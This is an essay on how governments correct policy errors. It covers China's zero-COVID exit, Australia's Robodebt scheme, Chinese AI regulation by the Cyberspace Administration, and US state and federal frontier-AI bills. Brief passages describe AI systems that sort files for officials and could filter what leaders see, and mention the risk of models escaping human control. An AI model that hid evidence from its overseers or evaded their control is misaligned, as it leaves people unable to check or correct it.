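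The government followed only half of it. In the same month, the Party's top leaders told officials to fight any speech that questioned the policy. When the head of the World Health Organization called zero-COVID unsustainable, censors removed his comments from Chinese social media. Local officials could lose their jobs over an outbreak but seldom over an unnecessary lockdown, so they spent heavily on testing. By late November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster, and the government still hadn't approved the most effective foreign vaccines for general use.

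On November 24, 2022, a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Protests spread to several cities. On December 7 the government dropped most of its zero-Covid restrictions. The protests may have sped up the decision, but the virus was already escaping control in several cities and local governments were running out of money, so it's hard to say which mattered most. The restrictions ended suddenly, in winter, and pharmacies quickly ran out of fever medicine.

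Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks after China ended its zero-COVID policy. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, estimated 1.87 million extra deaths among people over 30 in the first two months. They used obituaries from three universities, then used data on funeral-related internet searches to extend the result to the whole country. University staff and retirees aren't representative of China's population, and the estimate's range is very wide, from 0.7 million to 4.4 million.

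Even so, China's death rate looks lower than America's. The central estimate for China is about 1.3 deaths per thousand people, while the United States reported about 3.3 per thousand by the end of 2022. At the American rate, China would have lost more than 4.5 million people. Zero-COVID probably saved millions of lives, which makes it easy to overlook how badly the government prepared to end it.

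New Zealand is a more demanding comparison. It also eliminated the virus in 2020, but it gave up on elimination in October 2021 and vaccinated most of its adults before letting the virus spread. It had reported about 0.45 deaths per thousand people by the end of 2022. If China had matched that rate, roughly 640,000 people would have died instead of 1.87 million. New Zealand is richer and less crowded, so this comparison exaggerates what China could have done, but better preparation would probably have saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

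New Zealand's government also has few veto points, so concentrated authority alone can't explain why China prepared so badly for reopening. New Zealand's leaders published their reopening plans and debated them with reporters and an opposition. In China, planning openly for the end of zero-COVID would have meant admitting that the policy might have to end. Australia, which divides authority between national and state governments, also did well. Its states closed their borders to each other during outbreaks, and its death rate stayed far below America's even after it reopened.

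### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department then had its own case of error lock-in. From July 2015, it used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. The method, income averaging, divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 two-week periods, but Australian law based many benefits on what the person had actually earned in each period.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for six months. The student was entitled to every payment. Averaging the income over the year made it look as though they had earned A$1,000 in every two-week period, including those when they had no income, so the department demanded money back. The student then had to prove the department wrong, often with payslips from years before. Staff had used averaging before, but had checked cases by hand. At its peak, the automated system sent about as many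 letters each week as staff had sent in a year.

The Australian government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Families linked several suicides to the debt scheme.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging probably didn't comply with the law, and officials recognized that parliament might have to change the law. A new law would have given the Senate, which the government didn't control, a chance to examine the idea. But a 2015 submission to a cabinet committee indicated that no new law was necessary. According to the *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) of Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), one official intentionally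 misled another department while that submission was being prepared. Australia has many veto points, but proceeding without new legislation avoided most of them.

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in 2017. This police-patrol oversight failed because the Ombudsman depended on the department for information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that a second official intentionally misled the inquiry. The Ombudsman's report criticized how the department treated people but didn't question whether the debts were legal, and ministers then used the report to defend the scheme.

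Another warning came from a tribunal that hears benefits appeals. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department neither changed the scheme nor appealed, although an appeal might have led to a binding decision. The tribunal doesn't publish rulings at that level, so other people with the same problem couldn't learn from Carney's. Each person who appealed could win, but the system kept sending letters to everyone else.

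The courts finally ended this. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped two women sue in 2019. The department canceled the first woman's debt before a judge could rule on it. It did the same for the second, Deanna Amato, but her case went ahead because the government had taken her tax refund and she wanted the court to declare this unlawful. By September the government's top lawyer had advised that the government would probably lose. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and conceded the case.

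Correction went on for years. In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel the debts and to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The opposition won the 2022 election and set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. The commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It referred six people to the NACC, which at first declined to investigate them. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the NACC's inspector found this decision flawed because the head of the NACC had a conflict of interest. A former High Court judge then took over, and in March 2026 the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, eleven years after the events began.

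Robodebt happened in Australia, a rich democracy with independent courts, a free press and a skilled civil service. But authority over welfare payments was quite concentrated, because one national department calculated everyone's debts and no state could run the system differently. In that respect, Robodebt was more like Singapore's overpriced road charge, which also lasted for years under capable officials, than like the usual picture of a divided government. The victims were also poor and had little political influence, so ministers risked little by ignoring them. Unlike China, Australia had a judge whom the government couldn't dismiss and an opposition that gained by exposing the mistake. Correction was still slow, but the judge and the opposition made it hard for the government to avoid it forever.

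### Does a clean record mean fewer failures?

The mistakes in these cases eventually became public, but some failures never do, and a capable government may be better than others at hiding them. The political scientist Xuechen Niu calls this risk the Chancellor Trap, after the ministers who controlled which documents reached China's emperors. The emperor still made the final decision, but based it on what his ministers chose to show him. Niu thinks that AI systems that sort files and draft recommendations could give officials today a similarly filtered view.

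To look for signs of this, *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) tested whether a country became less likely to have any recorded AI incident in a given year after its public services became more digital. It covered ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index of online public services and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that draws on news reports. Because each year's incidents were matched with the previous year's index, the nine years of data gave eight observations per country, or 80 in total.

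A rise of 0.1 in the online services index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a chance of any recorded incident about 10 percentage points lower (coefficient −1.004). The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per million people. Niu sees this as a sign that digital administration affects whether any failures come to light, rather than how many do. But the test of incident numbers also used all 80 observations, so it seems to have included years with no incidents, which makes it a poor test of this idea.

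The main result has two possible explanations. Governments with better digital services may prevent more failures or fix them early, or they may handle complaints so smoothly that fewer reach a newspaper, even though just as many people suffer harm. Niu acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would lead to fewer reported failures.

The result may also be due to chance. Its p-value is below 0.10 but not below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with only ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.1 to +0.1. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since this kind of calculation tends to underestimate it when there are so few countries. A second version of the test passed the usual threshold, but it used only six countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never. The United Nations updates its index only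 every two years, so the 80 observations also contain fewer real changes than their number implies. The study accounted for change over time only as a steady trend, although AI and news about it expanded suddenly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Niu's measure is also narrower than state capacity and has little to do with centralization. A country can put its tax forms online and still have a weak regulator, or several competing ones. The study is best read as another reason to be wary of judging a government by its reported AI incidents.

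Niu uses Robodebt as an example of a computer system that hid the public's suffering from leaders. That is only partly right, since newspapers were reporting many complaints within eighteen months. Automation let the department make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, but ministers could see the complaints and chose not to act on them. A similar scandal in the Netherlands fits Niu's argument better. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and most of the public didn't hear about it for years. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

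One remedy Niu proposes is to make AI systems record what they leave out. A system that prepares welfare cases, for instance, would list the records it used, those it found but excluded, and why it excluded each one. Reviewers could then check whether it regularly ignored evidence in the claimant's favor, such as payslips. Someone outside the department would need to read the list, because Robodebt's officials continued the scheme despite legal advice that the debts were unlawful. Inspectors could also recheck a random sample of finished cases, including those nobody had complained about. If they found few errors, that would be evidence that the government makes few mistakes, not just that few are reported.

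## How has China regulated AI from the centre?

Xi Jinping tied himself personally to zero-COVID but seems to have kept more distance from AI regulation. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that state media didn't describe Xi as directing the rules. Sheehan traced many of their provisions to scholars and think tanks. By his account, Xi set the general goal of "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018 and left officials to work out the details.

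The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main job is to control what people read and post online. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs, so it has more political weight than an ordinary agency. Since 2021 it has issued a series of narrow regulations jointly with other agencies.

| Subject of the rules | Draft | Final text | In force | Agencies signing |
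|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 | 4 |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | 3 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 7 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | 4 |
| AI companions | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | 5 |

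None of these took more than about ten months from draft to final text. A general AI law has been much slower. China's cabinet announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing one, but the government then put it off. China still had no such law in November 2026, when an official at the state planning agency promised to speed up the work, according to the news outlet Caixin.

### From news feeds to AI companions

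The CAC regulated recommendation algorithms first because the Party had clashed with ByteDance in 2017. ByteDance's news apps let algorithms choose the headlines, which weakened the Party's control over public discussion. The rules that followed require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", a Party phrase for approved content, and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand. But they also let users turn off personalized recommendations, and they protect delivery workers whose schedules are set by algorithms, a danger that journalists and academics had drawn attention to.

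These rules also created the algorithm registry, which later rules reused. If an algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its developer must tell the government how it works, what data went into it and how secure the developer thinks it is. The public can see a shorter version of the filing. Developers must file separately for each algorithm, so some companies had to file more than five times for one app.

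The next rules dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Companies must label such material, check users' real names and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. The CAC finished these rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They technically covered most chatbots, but labels and consent do little to stop a chatbot from writing something false or forbidden. Less than five months later, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI.

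Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with both a visible label and hidden data in the file. In July 2026, rules took effect for AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a person and offer a continuing emotional relationship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and must notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is in danger. Every two hours, they must also remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been chatting.

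Only part of this concerns censorship. Western governments also worry about deepfakes and children's attachment to chatbots. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* argues that democracies could adopt some of these protections, but warns that terms such as "negative" content are so vague that officials can enforce them selectively.

### From a draft to a technical standard

According to Sheehan, a rule usually starts when the CAC persuades the Party's Central Committee that a problem needs attention. The CAC then writes a draft, often with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and asks the public for comments. Other agencies sign the final version, which commits them to help enforce it. Technical committees then turn the rule's general language into specific requirements. The most important of these committees, TC260, works under the CAC.

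China's rules on generative AI changed a lot between the draft and the final version. The April 2023 draft required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which nobody could guarantee for text from millions of websites. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version asked companies only to take effective measures to improve their data. It also exempted models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

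The CAC also revised its draft on AI companions. The public had about four weeks to comment on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the final version softened several requirements but strengthened protections for children.

So China's central regulator does listen to objections, at least before it commits to a final text. In both cases the critics argued about how to reach the government's goals without disputing the Party's right to control what a chatbot says.

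### What a company must do before release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it and show that it passes a set of tests. TC260 set out the details in a standard published in February 2024, which it later turned into a national standard.

The company first screens its training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then checks a random sample of at least 4,000 items from what remains, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

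The standard next requires a test of the model's answers, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct". The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should. Without that last limit, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss politics, history or religion at all. The Party decides which questions the model should answer or refuse.

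Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, which may explain why a government that takes censorship so seriously set the pass mark at only 90%. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a social media post on the same subject can reach millions.

TC260's practice guides are not formally binding, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes. But the CAC decides which models to approve, and approval is hard to get without meeting the security standard.

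Approval was slow at first. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but could not offer it to the public until the end of August. Some companies waited several months for an answer, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses, where the rules were lighter.

The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The rules were in force for just four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20. It could have risen because officials worked faster or because more companies applied.

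### Swings between control and growth

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods. They argue that China's leaders tighten control of AI when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind.

From 2017 to early 2020 the government wanted AI to grow and hardly regulated it. China's share of global investment in AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By 2020 Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. The economy soon recovered from the first lockdowns, growing by 8.4% in 2021. The government felt able to take on its technology companies, and it stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and issued its first rules on algorithms.

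The CAC softened its rules on generative AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that China had fallen behind in AI. China's economy grew only 3.1% that year, youth unemployment was rising, and the United States had just restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

The fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. Leaders became more confident, but the economy was still weak, and investment in Chinese AI startups had fallen by nearly half in a year. Singer and Sheehan therefore found it hard to predict what the government would do. The government has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on AI companions, but it has not returned to anything like the crackdown of 2021.

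Three changes of direction aren't much evidence for a general pattern, and China was strict from 2020 to 2022 for many reasons. But the theory explains the 2023 changes well. Leaders could easily see that American chatbots were better and that the economy was slowing, so they had a reason to correct rules that were too strict. These signs worked somewhat like Korea's export orders, but they could only reveal when rules were too strict, not when they were too weak.

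### Sheehan's argument about regulation and competition

In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) pointed out that China had had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and had largely caught up with the United States in that time. Sheehan was writing the day after President Trump signed an order on model testing in June 2026. Trump had called off the signing of a stricter version in May because he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

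Sheehan gives most of the credit for this to China's many excellent researchers and to large companies with strong engineering, and he doesn't claim that the rules caused it. He thinks money and computing power explain why American companies had regained some of their lead by 2026. He thinks policy matters much less than these factors.

But Sheehan does think the way China regulated AI helped it avoid serious damage. Officials describe their approach as "small, fast, flexible". Each rule dealt with one problem, reused tools such as the registry and left many details to standards that could change later. Regulators also learned from the work. When the CAC first met companies to discuss their algorithms, its staff understood so little that the companies had to use metaphors. After years of designing tests and reviewing results, the staff knew the technology much better, and Sheehan says enforcement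 became more reasonable.

China is a clear counterexample to the claim that any serious regulation would lose a country the AI race. But we can't measure how much regulation slowed Chinese companies, because nobody knows how quickly they would have caught up without the rules. The companies that gave up on generative AI in 2023 might have built something good, and DeepSeek's success isn't evidence either way.

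The rules also put few limits on research. A Chinese lab could train any model it liked while it waited for permission to offer an earlier one to the public. American proposals to test the most capable models before release would affect the leading labs more directly, although Sheehan is right that they would require far less paperwork.

His point about learning is more about state capacity than centralization. The CAC's staff became more competent because they did the same kind of work for years, with companies that had to answer their questions. A regulator in a more divided government could learn the same way if it had a stable remit and the power to make companies answer. But the CAC has mostly learned to judge models' output. Its experience in running tests would be useful for other dangers, though its staff would still need to learn to tell whether a model can help someone make a virus.

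### Ministries, companies and provinces

The CAC has rivals inside the government. The science ministry led AI policy in 2017 but lost influence when the focus shifted to online content. The planning agency, which focuses on economic growth, gained influence after 2022. It was the second of seven agencies to sign the rules on generative AI, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a sign of a ministry's influence, which affects its budget and its officials' careers.

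Companies influence regulation too. Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", and the CAC used it in the title of its rules. Companies also help write technical standards, which is one reason Wu sees them as a third regulator alongside central and local government. Their involvement brings in people who know the technology, but it also lets companies influence the tests they will have to pass.

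Local governments do much of the practical work. Provincial branches of the CAC receive the safety assessments for AI companions and review them every year. The industry ministry is organizing several cities to try out AI ethics reviews, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026).

Provinces and cities also compete for AI companies. Shanghai and Shenzhen passed their own laws to promote AI in 2022, before any national rule on chatbots, and Shanghai's law allowed officials to list minor offenses that they wouldn't punish. The northeastern province of Liaoning wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. To protect DeepSeek, which has its headquarters in Zhejiang, officials there reportedly screen investors before they can meet the company's managers and have told recruiters to leave its staff alone.

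Wu quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who showed that China has long tried policies in a few places before extending them nationwide. Brandeis similarly described American states as laboratories, but a state can keep an unusual law without Washington's permission, unless Congress or a court overrides it. In China the national leadership decides which experiments spread, so it can copy a good idea quickly, but a province can't keep a stricter rule that the leadership dislikes. Since local officials are mostly trying to attract companies, their experiments will show much more about how to promote AI than about how to make it safe.

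These groups can shape and delay a rule, but none of them can block what the top leadership has decided, so in Tsebelis's terms China still has one veto player. The leadership uses that power less often in AI policy than outsiders tend to assume.

### What about catastrophic risks?

The binding rules described so far mostly protect the Party's control of information or protect users from fraud, addiction and similar harms. None of them requires a developer to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or escape human control. The 2024 security standard told companies to pay attention to such dangers but set no test or pass mark for them. Its other tests wouldn't be suitable, because a model could pass a test with a 90% threshold while helping one in ten people who asked how to make nerve gas.

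China deals with these risks mainly through guidance. In September 2025, TC260 published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and the abuse of open models. The framework isn't binding but may indicate future standards, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The framework's recommendations include keeping the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A third version in September 2026 added AI agents and open-source models. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, as *AI Safety in China #23* reports, but the new clause gave developers no specific duties.

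The ethics review that several agencies introduced in March 2026 may be the closest thing to a binding duty. Organizations whose AI work poses ethical risks must set up an ethics committee, and outside experts must review some of the riskiest projects. *AI laws and regulation in China*, by the law firm CMS, lists highly autonomous decision-making systems among the sensitive cases if they could endanger people's safety or health. This review might catch some dangerous systems, but a general-purpose model doesn't have one intended use, so it isn't clear how many frontier models would need it.

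Sixteen companies also signed safety commitments around the time of R1's release, similar to those made by companies around the world at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists some voluntary steps from the autumn of 2026, such as the staged release of the model GLM-5.3. It also reported in August that its measures of risk from frontier models had risen severalfold, so the dangers may be growing faster than the precautions.

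Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so although the CAC can order a company to shut down a chatbot within China, it can't recall the model behind it. Developers say open models help security teams, who can inspect and modify them for defense (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026), but attackers can modify them too.

China's government has paid less attention to these risks partly because its advisers think they are less urgent. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

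That view may be changing. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator had highlighted loss of control over AI and its misuse in biology. In November the planning agency announced safety standards that would cover an AI system from development to use, although AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no text or timetable for the standards in the press reports.

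China's leaders can probably write binding rules for frontier models within a few months if they decide the models are a serious danger. They have had that ability since at least 2021 and used it first on news feeds and deepfakes. Concentrated authority let them act quickly on the risks they cared about without making them care about the worst ones.

### Enforcement and complaints

Enforcement increased in 2026, and labeling requirements were a main reason, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalized the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labeling rules. Both belong to ByteDance, so a company's size does not guarantee that it will escape penalties.

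By early September, a national campaign against the misuse of AI had removed over 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). It targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms children. These figures come from the CAC itself, and nobody outside the government knows how much illegal content it missed or how much harmless content it deleted.

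The fines are small. A company that breaks the rules on AI companions and endangers someone's life pays at most 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Companies have more to fear from an order to stop offering the service, which officials can give if a company refuses to fix a problem or the case is serious.

Providers of chatbots and deepfake tools must give users a way to report problems, and users can also complain to the authorities. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for harms such as deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by chatbots. The guidance makes it easier for victims to predict whether a lawsuit will succeed.

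The CAC is much harder to challenge. A company can sue an agency over a particular decision, but Chinese courts can't strike down the CAC's regulations, and the Party supervises the judges. A company also has good reason not to sue if it needs the CAC's approval for its next model. Test results aren't public, so outside researchers can't check whether the CAC approved a model it should have blocked.

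Outsiders can still test the models. Concordia AI publishes its own evaluations of frontier models, and a state-affiliated think tank reported that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Employees who know about a danger inside a company are in a weaker position. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that scholars added whistleblower protections to their draft AI law in 2025, but the draft is only a proposal.

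## How have the United States and the European Union regulated AI with divided authority?

China has hardly any binding rules on catastrophic risks from AI, although its leaders could write some within months. In the United States, three states have passed laws on those risks since September 2025, while Congress has passed none.

In the United States, the states began regulating AI first. The number of state AI laws of all kinds rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that President Trump warned states in December 2025 to stop regulating AI, but legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according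 to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 came first and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The plan must explain how the company protects its model weights and how it decides whether to use a model internally. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

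The table draws mainly on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three state laws with a later federal proposal.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
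| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not included | Yes |
| Ownership filings with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. Illinois then took features from both laws and added the audit. Its bill passed almost unanimously, with support from many Republicans.

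The states copied the text of one another's laws more than they learned from one another's results, so they only partly fit Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories. Hochul signed New York's law before California's SB 53 had taken effect, and SB 53 had been in force for only about five months when Illinois legislators voted, which was too soon for anyone to know whether it had prevented anything.

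All three laws also let companies write much of what they must comply with. A developer has to publish a plan and follow it, so a company with an undemanding plan can comply easily. Illinois's auditors will check whether developers follow their own policies, but these audits, though useful, won't reveal much if the policies are weak. None of the three laws requires a company to get a state's permission before releasing a model.

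### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to preempt state AI laws, or override them with national law. In 2025 the House considered a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The digital rights group EFF objected that states had responded to new problems faster than Congress and that the freeze would stop them from responding. Senators considered shortening the freeze to five years, then voted 99–1 in July to remove it. A later attempt to put a freeze in the annual defense bill also failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*.

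Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". The White House said it wouldn't target laws that protect children or prevent fraud.

A president can't repeal a state law, so the order worked mainly as a threat. Congress can override a state law, as can an agency using authority from Congress, and a court can strike one down if it violates the Constitution. Six months after the order, ABC News found no indication that the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) mentions suits over Colorado's AI Act by the Justice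 Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The accounts may differ because the department joined a case xAI had already started.

In 2024, Colorado passed an act to protect people from discrimination when AI helps decide matters like hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the act, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notifying people. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed, but Polis had wanted a weaker law for years and companies had lobbied hard for one.

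In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override parts of a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, judges won't have to follow it.

The June 2026 order on voluntary testing centralized authority in a different way, since it left state laws alone. Sheehan notes that the version Trump had refused to sign would have given the government 90 days with a new model instead of 30. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that month had far more force than either order because it relied on export powers Congress had already granted.

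### Proposals in Congress

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In July, they replaced its sections on frontier models with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Meanwhile, three senators were negotiating their own bill.

| | House draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
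|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A court, at the request of federal or state attorneys general | The Commerce Secretary, subject to court review | The federal government, subject to court review |
| State laws it would override | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | State AI laws, with the details unpublished |
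| Status in early December | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In committee, with changes planned | No published text or agreement |

The June draft borrowed heavily from the states. It had California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft also required large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. These auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, while Illinois's auditors only check compliance. But the draft would have overridden the three frontier laws and a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data.

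The FRONTIER Act added a power to stop models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If an auditor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a full written finding, and renewing it requires a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

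These limits are a good answer to the fear that an emergency power will last forever, because a mistaken order expires unless officials act to keep it in place. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have stopped the June letter to Anthropic, since the Commerce Department could say it was controlling exports.

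Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated an AI safety bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said the committee couldn't take up the bill until after the November elections. The senators reportedly came close to a deal again in late October, before their disagreements with Anthropic.

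Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Any that haven't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could still veto it. Because he wants light national rules and many Democrats want strict ones, Tsebelis's theory suggests there may be few laws that both sides prefer to the status quo.

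### A national minimum or a national maximum

Much of the argument over preemption is about whether a federal law should set a minimum or a maximum. States can go beyond a federal minimum, or floor, as they can by requiring employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage. They can't go beyond a federal maximum, or ceiling. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a federal minimum, but under a maximum developers would have 15 days in every state.

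Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the June draft would turn the states' minimum into a federal ceiling. Trahan moved toward the critics' position in November by proposing "floor preemption", under which the FRONTIER Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. But if one law requires a yearly audit that the public can read and another requires a secret audit every six months, people who care equally about safety could disagree about which is more protective.

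The best case for a national maximum starts with harm that crosses state borders, for which even Revesz accepted that national rules may be needed. States also lack the intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign threats. Congress could offer companies one rule for the whole country in exchange for something no state has obtained, such as a power to stop models. Refusing any preemption may mean losing that bargain.

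State rules can also contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave the example of laws that make websites check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. At the panel that Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes, he warned that small businesses might leave some states because they couldn't afford to comply. That is a real problem for AI products in general but a weak argument against the three frontier laws. Their main duties apply to companies with over half a billion dollars in revenue, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet all three deadlines. (It would still need to be faster in California if lives were in danger.)

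The strongest argument against a national maximum is that Congress would be slow to correct it. If the federal rule proved too weak, no state could fix it, and a new federal law would need both chambers and the president again. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said of a proposed three-year limit on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." States also supplied most of the ideas in the federal bills.

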